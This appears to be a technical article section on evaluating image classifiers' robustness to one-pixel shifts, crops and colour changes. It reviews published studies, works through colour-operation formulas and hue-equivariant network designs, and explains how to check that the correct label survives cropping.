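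### How a black border reversed a conclusion

Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, so many researchers expected them to give the same answer when an object moves slightly. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested this with pairs of images that differed by a one-pixel shift or change in size, made in four ways. The first moved a random crop of the photograph by one pixel. The second shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it at a random position in a black 224-pixel frame, and moved it by one pixel. The third did the same but filled the frame with colours blended from the photograph. The fourth kept the position and changed the size from 100 to 101 pixels.

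The crop removes information, and the two crops in a pair have slightly different edges. The black frame preserves the whole photograph but adds an unusual border. Some ImageNet pictures do have black borders, however. In some framed tests, the network's top answer changed for nearly 30% of the images, and modern networks did worse in several comparisons. With the black frame, a one-pixel shift changed the older VGG16's answer in 11% of cases and ResNet-50's in 29%.

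Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*. They trained 12 architectures on frames from YouTube videos, each both from scratch and from ImageNet weights, and used the same random crops and resizing for all 24 models. To test translation, they moved the evaluation crop within the picture, which required no border. More accurate models were also more stable. Gu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the border in the earlier work, which made the test images very different from the training images.

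The earlier results support this explanation. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the framed photograph, a one-pixel change altered about 10% of the modern networks' answers at sizes near 220 pixels and about 30% near 100 pixels. Some of that increase may be geometric, because one pixel is 1% of the width of a 100-pixel picture but less than 0.5% of the width of a 220-pixel one. They also tested 1,000 images without a frame, sorted by how closely each resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. Moving the crop by one pixel almost never changed the answer for the most typical images, but did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones.

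The results depend on the networks' weights as well as the frame. The 11% and 29% above are for networks from the Keras library. The same two architectures from PyTorch, another library, scored 18% and 20%, so most of the modern network's apparent disadvantage was specific to the Keras weights. When Azulay and Weiss moved a crop instead, the Keras networks still differed (5% for VGG16 and 14% for ResNet-50), but the PyTorch ones did not (both about 6%). Gu and colleagues removed this source of variation too by training every model in the same way. They also counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the shift, whereas the earlier test counted every change of answer. Their study changed the border, the training and the score together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

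The two studies also measured different kinds of invariance. Azulay and Weiss distinguish a system that is invariant to shifts of any pattern from one that is invariant only for patterns like those in its training data. Their framed test shows that the networks lack the broader invariance, while the moving crop in the later study tests something closer to the narrower one. To learn whether a camera's slight movement will affect a classifier, a tester should move the crop. A frame can test how far invariance extends beyond familiar images, but its result should not be reported as sensitivity to position alone.

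In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss tested newer networks by searching, for each image, for a one-pixel move of the crop that would change the predicted class. No such move existed for 86% of images with ResNet-50, 94% with the larger and more accurate ConvNeXt-L, and 93% with DINOv2, which broadly agrees with Gu's finding. The underlying representation was less stable. To measure it, they looked up the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. With DINOv2, a one-pixel move could change the match in about 38% of cases. A test that counts only changes of class would miss this, although it could matter to anyone using the representation for image search.

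### Networks built to be shift invariant

Much of the sensitivity to position comes from downsampling, in which a network keeps only every second value of a grid in each direction. If the image moves by one pixel, the network keeps a different set of values. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, solved this by comparing the four possible sets and keeping the one with the largest overall magnitude. Moving the image only changes where that set lies on the grid, so the network selects the same content.

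The first test used circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. On CIFAR-10, the new networks gave the same class before and after the shift in 100% of cases, compared with 90.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18. The new networks were just as consistent before training.

They then padded the images with three rows of black pixels on every side and cut random 32-pixel crops, which is closer to a real crop test. Consistency fell to between 92.5% and 96.3%, depending on the network and how much it blurred its features before downsampling. The ordinary networks scored between 88.9% and 91.4%. A crop shift removes pixels on one side and brings in new ones on the other, and each layer spreads this difference further into the image. The networks in this test also used zero padding instead of the circular padding that the guarantee requires.

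*Lost in Translation* found the same limit in AFC, a different network that is exactly invariant to circular shifts. Shifman and Weiss could change the most similar picture for about 10% of images, and the predicted class for 2.7%, by moving a real crop one pixel. These rates were the lowest of any unmodified network they tested, so the design does help with real crops. But "100% shift invariant" describes circular shifts, which no camera produces, so a crop test still has to measure how the network responds to real crops.

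Preprocessing can also add stability. Shifman and Weiss scored every 140-pixel window of a 224-pixel image by a fixed rule and gave the network only the highest-scoring window. If the image moves slightly, the same window usually wins. For an image n pixels wide, a window of k pixels and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that some shift changes the answer is at most

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²,

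provided that the winning window is equally likely to be anywhere. For these sizes and a one-pixel shift, that is 9%. The share of images for which DINOv2's most similar picture survived every one-pixel move rose from 62% to about 95%, at a cost of about 1.5 points of accuracy. The network itself was unchanged.

### The best of 324 crops

Cropping can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues resized each image to 36 scales, from 10 to 1,024 pixels on the shorter side, and cut a 224-pixel square around each of nine points. If the resized image didn't fill the square, they padded it with black. This gave 324 versions of each image, from a tiny picture in a black frame to a close-up of one corner. They counted an image as correctly classified if the network was right on at least one version.

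By this measure, ViT-B/32, a transformer trained on ImageNet, classified 98.91% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 82.59% when it received only the standard central crop. For both figures, a prediction counted as correct if it matched the original label or any label from a later re-annotation. The accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012, rose from 61.76% to 93.48%.

These scores are upper bounds because they measure the probability that at least one crop in the set is classified correctly, whereas an ordinary crop test averages accuracy over crops. Finding that crop requires the correct label, which a classifier in use doesn't have. The score can also reward inconsistency. If a network had a 1% chance of being right on each crop, and the crops were independent, it would be right at least once for 96% of images. Real crops of one photograph are far from independent, but the score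 still favours networks whose answers vary between crops. Taesiri and colleagues give 32.4% as the score for guessing, which corresponds to 324 different guesses among 1,000 classes.

They also repeated the calculation with only the 36 most useful of the 324 crops. Guessing would then score 3.6%, yet ViT-B/32 still reached 97.88%. This is better evidence that the networks recognise most of the objects when the framing suits them, although choosing the crops by their success favours a high score. So some of the errors on unaltered images are already caused by framing. A moderate crop will correct some of these errors and cause new ones, and the overall drop in accuracy will show only the net effect.

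The study also shows that crop position can matter much more on other datasets than on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, the best zoom around the centre worked for 96.8% of ImageNet images, and the best zoom around each of the eight other points worked for 94.5% to 95.9%. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them, the figures were 46.5% for the centre and only 21% to 28% for the other points. Just enlarging the pictures and cropping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from below 1% to 14.58%. Testers who move from ImageNet to such a dataset should expect very different results from central and off-centre crops.

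### Tight crops around single objects

The largest recent crop experiment uses boxes drawn by people. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-annotated the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, on which most ImageNet results are based. They drew a box around every immediately noticeable object that belongs to one of the 1,000 classes. Cutting out each box gave 96,051 crops, which cover 33% of the original image on average. They also made 38,628 expanded crops by enlarging a box in all directions until it was about to touch another box. These cover 82% of the image on average and contain only one annotated object.

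The models tested included EVA-02, a large transformer that was the most accurate of them on whole images, and DINOv3, which is self-supervised. SigLIP2-g learned from images paired with text, and Gemma 4 is a multimodal language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| Model | Whole image | Largest object's crop | All tight crops | Expanded crops |
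|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4 | 80.6 | 58.0 | 77.8 |
| DINOv3 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 55.4 | 74.4 |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 75.4 | 69.8 | 59.7 | 65.8 |

On all tight crops, accuracy fell by 33.5 points for EVA-02 and 32.3 for DINOv3, but by only 15.7 for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 was the only multimodal language model that Volkov and colleagues tested on crops, so its smaller drop may not apply to other such models. It also started from a much lower score and beat EVA-02 by less than two points on the crops. SigLIP2-g had the highest accuracy on crops and a fairly small drop.

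Some of the drop is due to the scoring. On a whole image, a correct label for any annotated object counts, and a third of the images have several annotated objects. On a tight crop, the model has to name the object in that box. For a photograph of a desk, the model can get the whole image right by naming the computer mouse, but on the crops it also has to identify the keyboard and the window shade.

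In the column for the largest object, which has one crop per image, the drop was 10.8 points for EVA-02 and 5.6 for Gemma 4. If this column covers the 48,114 images that contain a valid class, accuracy on the remaining crops works out to about 35% for EVA-02 and 50% for Gemma 4. Most of the gap between the two drops therefore comes from secondary objects. Many of those crops contain few pixels, so they combine tight framing with heavy enlargement, and the experiment has no sharpness control to separate the two effects.

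Accuracy was 6 to 20 points higher on the expanded crops than on the tight ones, and Volkov and colleagues conclude that additional context helps. That is plausible, but the two sets contain different objects. The expanded set leaves out every box that overlaps another, which removes many crowded scenes and partly hidden objects. A fair measure of context would compare tight and expanded crops of the same 38,628 boxes.

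### Were these models trained on full images?

Volkov and colleagues suggest that the supervised models lost the most because they were trained on full images and not optimised for small, tightly cropped objects, while multimodal language models were trained on more diverse data. The training recipes only partly support this explanation.

DINOv3 does not fit the explanation, because it lost 32.3 points even though cropping was central to its training. According to *DINOv3* (2025), the model's self-supervised training used two large crops of 256 pixels and eight small ones of 112 pixels from every image. A later stage increased the large crops to 512 or 768 pixels and some of the small ones to 336.

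Two other features of the set-up may explain the loss. The first is the classifier. Volkov and colleagues did not train DINOv3 to name ImageNet classes, but classified each crop using the 11 labelled images with the most similar DINOv3 representations. These were probably ordinary ImageNet photographs. If so, tight crops were compared with whole scenes, and the mismatch would lie in the reference images rather than in the network's training. The second is the training objective of matching small crops to large ones, which could make DINOv3 represent a crop of a keyboard much like the desk around it. That helps in recognising the scene but not in naming the keyboard. Scoring DINOv3 against a reference set of tight crops would help to separate these two explanations.

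For EVA-02 and the other supervised models, the answer depends on the crop range used in fine-tuning. The standard ImageNet recipe uses random crops as small as 8% of the image area, and each crop keeps the label of the whole photograph. If a crop lands on the keyboard in a picture labelled "computer mouse", the network learns to answer "mouse". The training therefore includes small crops but mislabels many secondary objects, which would be consistent with the low accuracy on their boxes. One could test this by counting how often a supervised model gives a tight crop the original label of its photograph instead of the label of the box.

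A model trained on diverse data can still handle tight crops poorly. Taesiri and colleagues report that CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web, works best at a particular scale with enough background and struggles with tightly cropped objects. Zooming in on the centre raised the accuracy of all the ImageNet-trained networks they tested, but not that of CLIP.

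## Building a colour test

A colour change doesn't move, resize or crop the objects in an image, so a colour test needs no controls for position, scale or missing parts. However, most colour operations also change properties other than the one they are named after, by an amount that depends on the image.

### Seven operations

A pixel p = (R, G, B) is three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Its luma, L = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, approximates how light it looks. The table shows what each operation does to the pixel (200, 100, 50), a brownish orange.

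| Operation | Formula | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | bp | b = 0.5 | (100, 50, 25) |
| Contrast | m + c(p − m) | c = 0.5, m = 110 | (155, 105, 80) |
| Saturation | L + s(p − L) | s = 0.5 | (162, 112, 87) |
| Greyscale | (L, L, L) | | (124, 124, 124) |
| Hue rotation | add an angle θ to the hue | θ = 120° | (50, 200, 100) |
| Inversion | 255 − p | | (55, 155, 205) |
| Channel gains | (g₁R, g₂G, g₃B) | gains 0.8, 1, 1.3 | (160, 100, 65) |

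Here m is the mean luma of the whole image, though some software uses a fixed mid-grey instead. Saturation blends each pixel with its greyscale version, so s = 0 gives the greyscale image. ImageNet-C also includes brightness and contrast changes at fixed strengths.

Hue rotation usually works in HSV, a colour space whose coordinates are hue, saturation and value. The value V is the largest of the three channels. If the smallest is M, the saturation is (V − M)/V, and the hue is an angle:

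- 60° × (G − B)/(V − M) if red is largest (plus 360° if negative)
- 120° + 60° × (B − R)/(V − M) if green is largest
- 240° + 60° × (R − G)/(V − M) if blue is largest

The rotation adds θ to this angle, subtracts 360° if necessary, and converts back to RGB with the same saturation and value.

### A "pure" hue rotation also changes lightness

For (200, 100, 50), V is 200 and M is 50, so the hue is 60° × 50/150 = 20°. Rotating it by 120° gives a hue of 140°, which is the green (50, 200, 100), with the same three numbers in different channels. Luma weights green about five times as heavily as blue, so the pixel's luma rises from 124 to 144. After a rotation of 240° the pixel is (100, 50, 200), a violet with a luma of 82. All three colours have the same brightness in HSV because their largest channel is 200.

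Strong colours change much more. Half a turn changes pure yellow, (255, 255, 0), which has a luma of 226, to pure blue, which has a luma of 29. Hue rotation can also create or remove edges. If the orange pixel lies next to a grey one with a luma of 124, a greyscale copy shows no boundary between them. After the 120° rotation, the grey pixel is unchanged and the other is 20 levels lighter, which creates a visible edge, so even a network that ignores colour completely could still give a different answer.

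To check whether hue rotation has affected accuracy by changing lightness, a tester can convert both the original and the hue-rotated images to greyscale and compare the model's accuracy on the two sets. Any difference must come from the altered pattern of lightness, because neither set contains colour. This check works best with models that are reasonably accurate on greyscale images.

The tester can also avoid most of the problem by rotating hue in a perceptual colour space such as CIELAB. One of its coordinates is lightness, and the other two run from green to red and from blue to yellow. Hue is the angle in the plane of those two, and chroma, the strength of the colour, is the distance from grey. Changing the angle keeps lightness and chroma fixed, but some of the resulting colours don't exist in RGB. For example, the only blue with the luma of pure yellow is a very pale one, about (222,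 222, 255). The tester can reduce the chroma of each image until every rotated version fits, and use the unrotated image with the same reduced chroma as the baseline.

Software packages also rotate hue in different ways. Some rotate the RGB values about the grey axis, the line on which R = G = B. This matches the HSV method exactly at 120°, but at 60° it turns the orange pixel into (133, 183, 33), whereas HSV gives (150, 200, 50). The method therefore needs to be recorded along with the angle.

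### Clipping, order and random jitter

An 8-bit image file can't store values below 0 or above 255, so software clips anything outside that range to the nearest limit. Raising the brightness of the RGB colour (200, 100, 50) by half should give (300, 150, 75), but the file will contain (255, 150, 75). Clipping has moved the hue from 20° to 25° and lowered the saturation from 75% to 71%. It also erases detail wherever a whole region reaches the limit, and darkening the image afterwards can't restore it. Testers should keep fractional and out-of-range values until the last step, clip once, and report the share of pixels clipped at each severity.

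Clipping can make the order of operations matter. Suppose a grey pixel has a value of 200 in an image with a mean luma of 100, and the test applies a brightness factor of 1.5 and a contrast factor of 0.5. If contrast comes first, the pixel goes to 150 and then 225. If brightness comes first and the software clips after each step, the pixel goes to 255 instead of 300, and reducing the contrast about the new mean of roughly 150 then gives about 203. Without clipping, both orders would give 225. For other pairs of operations, the order matters even without clipping. Halving the brightness and then inverting turns 200 into 155, while inverting first gives about 28.

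Colour jitter applies several of these operations at once, and some libraries also shuffle their order. This is useful in training but makes errors hard to explain. If a model fails on an image that is 20% darker, 30% less saturated and shifted 15° round the colour circle, any one of the changes could be responsible, or only their combination. Averaging over random draws also gives much of the weight to mild changes. With a brightness factor drawn uniformly from 0.6 to 1.4, half of the draws change brightness by less than 20%.

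A test meant to find which colour operation causes a model's errors should change one operation at a time, at fixed severities. Once the single effects are known, the tester can try pairs of operations. A tester who uses jitter should save the values drawn for each image, to estimate afterwards how strongly each one is related to the errors.

### Plausible and impossible colours

Photographs often change colour because of a different lamp or camera setting, which multiplies the three channels by different gains, to a good approximation. Red, green and blue gains of 1.2, 1 and 0.7 imitate warmer light and turn a mid-grey wall, (128, 128, 128), light brown, (154, 128, 90). Hue rotation leaves the wall grey but can turn a yellow banana blue, which no ordinary change of lighting does.

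Tests with plausible changes, such as shifts in white balance and exposure, estimate how much accuracy a model will lose in use. The range of shifts should come from the cameras and lighting the model will be used with. Brightness factors also have to account for how image files encode light. The stored value is usually about the light intensity to the power 1/2.2, so halving it corresponds to reducing the light to about 22%, or by more than two photographic stops. To imitate an exposure one stop darker, the brightness factor should be about 0.73.

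Images of objects in impossible colours, such as blue bananas, measure how much the model relies on colour rather than shape and texture. Since nearly all bananas are yellow or green, colour is a sensible clue, and a large drop in accuracy doesn't make the model unfit for use. The drop can still reveal a risk if the objects will appear in colours that were rare in training. If a class is defined by colour, changing the colour may make the original label wrong.

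Rotating the hue of the whole image changes the object's surroundings too, turning grass magenta and altering people's skin. If the model then fails, the cause could be the object's colour or the strange scene around it. Using an outline of the object to recolour it and the background separately can distinguish these causes. The same angle also changes some images much more than others. A black-and-white photograph is unaffected at any angle, so it helps to report results separately for weakly and strongly coloured images.

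### Which classes need colour

Overall accuracy hides large differences between classes. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) converted the ImageNet validation images to greyscale and classified them with GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014. Performance fell by 60% for fruits, 43% for vegetables and 67% for dishes of food. It fell by only 3% for wheeled vehicles and 1% for measuring instruments, and didn't change for electronic equipment or seats. The network often mistook food in the greyscale images for tableware, cookware or fungi.

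Alsallakh and colleagues found that the artefacts which lost little came in many colours in the training images, so the network had to learn other features. The exceptions support this explanation, because their training images showed particular colours. Lifeboats lost 84%, tennis balls 58% and lipsticks 42%, even though many of these objects have distinctive shapes. A greyscale image is therefore further from the training data for some classes, such as lifeboats, than for others, such as cars, which are often grey.

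They also traced the effect inside the network. Of the four features most relevant to strawberries at one intermediate layer, the first responded to red objects, the next two to dots and bumps, and the fourth to triangular natural objects. Neither greyscale nor unripe strawberries activated the first feature, and the network often misclassified both.

These percentages are changes in precision, which is the share of images assigned to a group that actually belong to it, but the discussion treats them as losses of accuracy. The two can differ because precision also falls when the network wrongly assigns other images to the group. A repeat of the test should report accuracy on each class's own images.

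### Negatives and colour casts

Inverting an image into a negative is a severe test because it reverses light and dark as well as hue. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) trained a small version of VGG on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from 82.8% on normal images to 61.4% on colour-shifted ones and 32.7% on negatives. Adding colour shifts to the training raised accuracy to 80.5% on shifted images but only to 51.3% on negatives.

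Le and Kayal suspected that the first layer confuses edges with particular colours, so they replaced it with units that respond only to the size of a local difference. Each unit subtracts the average from a small patch, applies a filter to each channel, and takes the absolute value of the result. Inverting the image reverses the sign of every difference but leaves its absolute value unchanged. With these units, the network scored 76.3% on negatives and 77.5% on normal images. Discarding absolute colour lowered the score on normal images.

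In *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hu and Shi tested colour casts by blending 50,000 ImageNet images with each of 27 solid colours in turn. They made the colours by setting each channel to 0, 127 or 255, and blended them at a transparency of 0.4. Blending with any solid colour also reduces contrast, so the mid-grey blend can act as a control. ResNet-50 scored 85.8% on the originals, 81.9% with mid-grey, 51.7% with pure green and 49.3% with magenta, so most of the drop with green and magenta came from the colour rather than the lost contrast. With green, AlexNet, the oldest of the six networks they compared, fell from 71.6% to 11.6%, while GoogLeNet fell only from 75.9% to 66.4%.

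Hu and Shi's experiment shows that strong colour casts can greatly reduce accuracy, but not which colours are worst. In one comparison, green did more harm than red or blue, and they suggested that the training set contained too many green pictures. In a second comparison, of ResNets with different depths, green did slightly less damage to ResNet-50 than red or blue did. The same network with the same yellow blend also scored 63.8% in one comparison and 43.0% in the other. ResNet-50's accuracy on the unaltered images is almost ten points above its usual 76.1%, which suggests that the sample included images from the training set.

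They also concluded that deeper ResNets are no more robust to colour shifts. But the green blend lowered ResNet-18's score by 34.9 points and ResNet-152's by 27.0, even though ResNet-152 started from a higher score.

### Accuracy as the hue turns

Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, measured accuracy at hue rotations from −180° to 180° on eight datasets. They compared ordinary ResNets with a colour-equivariant design, which shares what it learns about a shape across hues, and trained both with and without colour jitter. The table gives per cent accuracy on the original images, followed by the average over all rotations. Flowers-102 has 102 kinds of flower, and Stanford Cars has different models of car. The equivariant network in the table uses colour-equivariant layers only in its first two stages.

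| Network | Flowers-102 | Stanford Cars | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 / 13.4 | 76.5 / 55.6 | 93.7 / 85.3 | 69.7 / 54.7 |
| Ordinary with jitter | 68.8 / 68.4 | 80.6 / 80.7 | 93.0 / 92.9 | 69.4 / 67.1 |
| Equivariant | 68.4 / 33.3 | 77.1 / 68.2 | 93.9 / 91.4 | 70.0 / 62.3 |
| Equivariant with jitter | 71.7 / 71.4 | 80.3 / 80.3 | 93.9 / 93.8 | 69.4 / 68.7 |

The ordinary network lost 53 points on flowers but only 8 on CIFAR-10, whose classes are broad categories such as ships and dogs. On flowers, its accuracy fell quickly with even small hue shifts. The jittered network's accuracy stayed nearly constant, at about the level of a network that received greyscale images. The equivariant network's accuracy peaked at hue shifts of −120°, 0° and 120° and dipped in between.

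Jitter was much more effective than the equivariant design alone, but it also made the rotated images largely familiar to the network. Without jitter, the equivariant design raised average accuracy over the rotations on all four datasets in the table. AugMix, a general-purpose augmentation method that blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the ordinary network's accuracy on unaltered flowers to 75.5%, but the network still averaged only 16.0% over the rotations.

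Discarding colour also makes a network less sensitive to hue, but how much accuracy it loses depends on the task. In another experiment by Lengyel and colleagues, networks had to name both a handwritten digit and its colour, with few training examples for some combinations. A greyscale network scored 24.2%, an ordinary network 71.6% and an equivariant one 91.4%. For many photographs the loss is small. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) trained ResNets on colour and greyscale versions of six datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Stanford Cars. Average error differed by less than 1.2 points between the two versions of each dataset, though the test images apparently had no hue rotation.

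### How hue-equivariant convolution works

A function is equivariant to a change in its input if its output changes in a predictable way, and invariant if its output stays the same. A hue-equivariant network can recognise a shape in any hue while keeping information about the hue.

In an ordinary first layer, a filter has three weights at each position, one for each colour channel. Lengyel and colleagues added copies of the filter with the weights rotated about the grey axis. With three copies, 120° apart, each rotation moves the weights from one channel to the next. For example, a one-pixel filter with weights (1, 0, 0) measures red, and its two rotated copies measure green and blue. For the pixel (200, 100, 50), the three responses are 200, 100 and 50. A hue rotation of 120° changes the pixel to (50, 200, 100), which shifts the same responses by one place, to 50, 200 and 100.

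This works for any filter. If H is the rotation matrix, x the pixel and w the weights, then

(Hx) · w = x · (H⁻¹w),

because a rotation preserves dot products. Turning the hue of the image therefore has the same effect as turning the filter the other way, and the layer already contains the turned filters. Later layers store the responses in an extra dimension and use the same weights for each place in it, so the shift carries through the network. Taking the maximum over that dimension then gives an answer that doesn't depend on the shift. In the example, the maximum is 200 both before and after the rotation. The guarantee holds only for the angles built into the network, which explains the peaks at multiples of 120°.

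Rotation can also produce colours outside the valid range. For example, rotating pure red by 60° about the grey axis gives (170, 170, −85), and no image can contain a negative blue value. Clipping that value to 0 breaks the equation above, because the recoloured image is no longer an exact rotation of the original. Using three copies avoids this problem because the rotations only rearrange the red, green and blue values.

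Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by recolouring the image instead of the filters. Their network's first layer makes several copies of the input, each with its hue shifted in HSL, a colour space similar to HSV, so every copy contains valid colours. They tested the network on coloured handwritten digits whose hues differed between training and testing. An ordinary network's error rose from 1.5% on familiar hues to 57.4% on new ones, although the second figure varied widely between training runs. Their three-copy network had an error of 1.8% in both cases, and the earlier design with three copies did equally well.

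With four copies, the earlier design is no longer exact. Yang and colleagues compared it with their own design on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. On new hues, the earlier design had an error of 0.60%, theirs made no errors, and an ordinary network had an error of 51.3%. The two designs differed by a factor of more than a thousand in their measured departure from perfect equivariance, but most of that difference had little effect on the answers.

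Researchers can also change the hue of one object alone in these scenes. *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance* (2026) compares a newer network with both earlier designs, using training scenes in which the floor, background and object all have warm hues. In one test set all three have cold hues, and in another only the object does. The second set is harder to correct by shifting the hue of the whole image, because no single hue rotation restores the training colours.

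Equivariance to hue doesn't help with every colour shift. Yang and colleagues also trained networks on tissue images from three hospitals and tested them on images from another. The 2023 hue-equivariant design had an error of 28.8%, compared with 28.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A saturation-equivariant version reduced the error to 16.1%. A model's score on a hue test may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on images from a new laboratory.

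### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Standard ImageNet training still produces networks that rely on colour. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 with random resized crops and RandAugment, a common set of random alterations that normally includes saturation but not hue. The network's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% on greyscale images and dropped sharply at certain hue rotations. They trained a second network partly to imitate a model whose input came from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. The second network's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 64.6% on greyscale images and stayed nearly level at all hue rotations.

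The web-trained model CLIP also responds to the loss of colour, though it is harder to say how strongly. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity between CLIP's representations of a picture and its greyscale copy of about 0.90 for AI-generated pictures and 0.89 for human-made ones. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two representations point in the same direction. The paper describes the difference as relatively small, but similarity doesn't show how many classifications would change. Measuring that requires the accuracy on both versions.

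Models can still infer something about colour from a greyscale picture. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could predict an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, from a network's representation of a greyscale picture. The classifier did better than chance for all five networks, but was significantly less accurate than with colour pictures. For three networks later used in multimodal language models, its accuracy on greyscale pictures was 43% to 44%. After the networks were trained further as part of those models, accuracy fell to 36.8% in Molmo and 30.8% in mPLUG-Owl, but hardly changed in PaliGemma. A colour test of CLIP alone is therefore weak evidence about a larger model built on it.

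CLIP also has trouble with neutral colours as concepts. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) found in *Color in Visual-Language Models* that CLIP usually named the colour of artificial coloured images correctly but rarely chose white, grey or black. If a greyscale test requires the model to name colours, the model's errors may reflect this weakness rather than a general inability to recognise greyscale images.

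*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent colour test of vision-language models. It uses 493 images with questions whose answers don't depend on colour. It rotates the hue by 90°, 180° and 270° in HSV, separately for the whole image, the object in the question and the largest unrelated region, which gives nine altered versions of each image. People then removed images whose changes looked unnatural or were barely visible, so the test contains fewer impossible colours than hue rotation alone would produce.

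A model gets credit for an image only if it answers correctly on the original and all nine altered versions. InternVL2.5-78B scored 86.2%, Gemini 2 Flash 70.7% and GPT-4o 46.2%. Liang and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's score as sensitivity to colour, but errors unrelated to colour also lower the score. A model with a 92.6% chance of answering each version correctly, regardless of colour and independently of its other answers, would also score about 46%. GPT-4o's score rose to 69.9% when it reasoned step by step before answering, so a fixed limit in how it processes colour cannot explain all of its errors. These models are now several generations old, and a repeat with current ones should report accuracy separately for the originals and each type of recolouring to show how much of the loss is due to colour.

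## Checking that the correct label survives

Accuracy can drop on cropped or recoloured images because the model fails on images that people could still recognise, or because the alteration has destroyed the evidence for the expected label. Only the first is a fault in the model. Testers therefore have to check for label preservation at each severity level, meaning that the original label is still correct and can be recovered from the altered image.

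Suppose a model classifies 90% of whole images correctly. The tester makes one crop of each image, and one crop in ten loses its label. The model scores 5% on those crops, where it can only guess from the background, and 80% on the rest. Measured accuracy is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5%.

That is a drop of 17.5 points, but the drop on valid crops is only 10 points.

The 10-point figure assumes that the model was 90% accurate on both groups of images before cropping. This is often false, because small objects near the edge are easy to crop out and also hard to recognise. If the model had scored 70% on the originals of the lost crops, it would have scored 92.2% on the others, and the drop on valid crops would be 12.2 points. A tester who has saved the model's answers on the originals can avoid the assumption by computing standard accuracy only on the images whose crops are valid.

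Leaving out invalid crops also changes the sample, since the images that remain tend to have large, central objects. The tester should report the share of crops removed at each severity. If the crops are nested, an object visible in the smallest crop is visible in all the larger ones, so the tester can use the images that pass the check at the highest severity as a fixed set for every severity.

### Comparing crops with object boxes

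The easiest check is to compare each crop with the bounding box around the labelled object. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Re-labeling ImageNet* to estimate how often the standard training crop misses the object. They drew 100 random crops from each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with each crop covering between 8% and 100% of the image. In 8% of cases, the crop did not overlap the box at all.

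They also report that only 23.5% of the crops had an intersection over union above 50%. This measure is the area shared by the crop and the box, divided by the total area they cover. It is low whenever the crop and the box differ greatly in size, so the other 76.5% did not necessarily lose their labels. For example, an uncropped photograph scores 20% if the object's box fills a fifth of the frame, even though the whole object is visible.

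The share of the box that lies inside the crop is more useful for checking labels. If it is zero, the label is lost. If the whole box is inside, the label usually survives, unless the object is tiny or the enlargement has blurred it. People need to look at the crops in between, because a quarter of a dog may be its face or a patch of fur. Boxes contain some background, so a crop can overlap a corner of the box without showing any of the object. The true share of crops that miss the object is therefore probably a little above 8%.

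The 8% figure is an average over a wide range of crop sizes, and most of the misses presumably come from small crops. A test at fixed severities therefore needs a separate estimate for each severity. In the earlier example, with a 100-pixel object in the middle of a 224-pixel image, even a square crop at the lower limit of 8% of the image's area is 63 pixels wide and always overlaps the object. The misses come from objects that are smaller or further from the centre, and from narrower crops.

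### When another label becomes the right one

Yun and colleagues show a photograph labelled "ox" that also contains a barn and a fence, both ImageNet classes. A test that crops the photograph to just the barn but keeps the original label marks the correct answer, "barn", as wrong and accepts "ox". Similarly, *Label Refinery* (Bagherinezhad, Horton and colleagues, 2018) shows a crop from a picture labelled "Persian cat" that leaves out the cat. A ResNet-50 classified the crop as "golf ball".

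One remedy is to accept every valid label. If Y_n is the set of valid labels for image x_n, the accuracy over N images is

(1/N) Σ 1[ f(x_n) ∈ Y_n ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the model's answer is in the set and 0 otherwise. For a crop, Y_n must list the objects visible in that crop. If the tester reuses the list for the whole photograph, "ox" still counts as correct for the barn. Boxes around every object, like those that Volkov and colleagues drew for the validation set, let the tester work out a new list for each crop.

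A box check can't detect a crop that shows the right object but too little of it to identify. Bagherinezhad and colleagues took crops from pictures of dough and of butternut squash. The crops look much the same, although the whole photographs are easy to tell apart. A ResNet-50 divided its prediction among dough, butternut squash, burrito, French loaf and spaghetti squash. Both crops would pass a box check, because the labelled object fills them.

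A larger classifier can also label the crops. Yun and colleagues removed the final averaging step from a strong network to get a separate prediction for each cell of a 15 by 15 grid, then averaged the cells inside each training crop. A ResNet-50 trained on these labels reached 78.9% standard accuracy, compared with 77.5% when trained on the original labels. Accuracy did not improve when the same classifier supplied only one label for the whole picture, so the gain came from allowing several labels and matching them to the crop.

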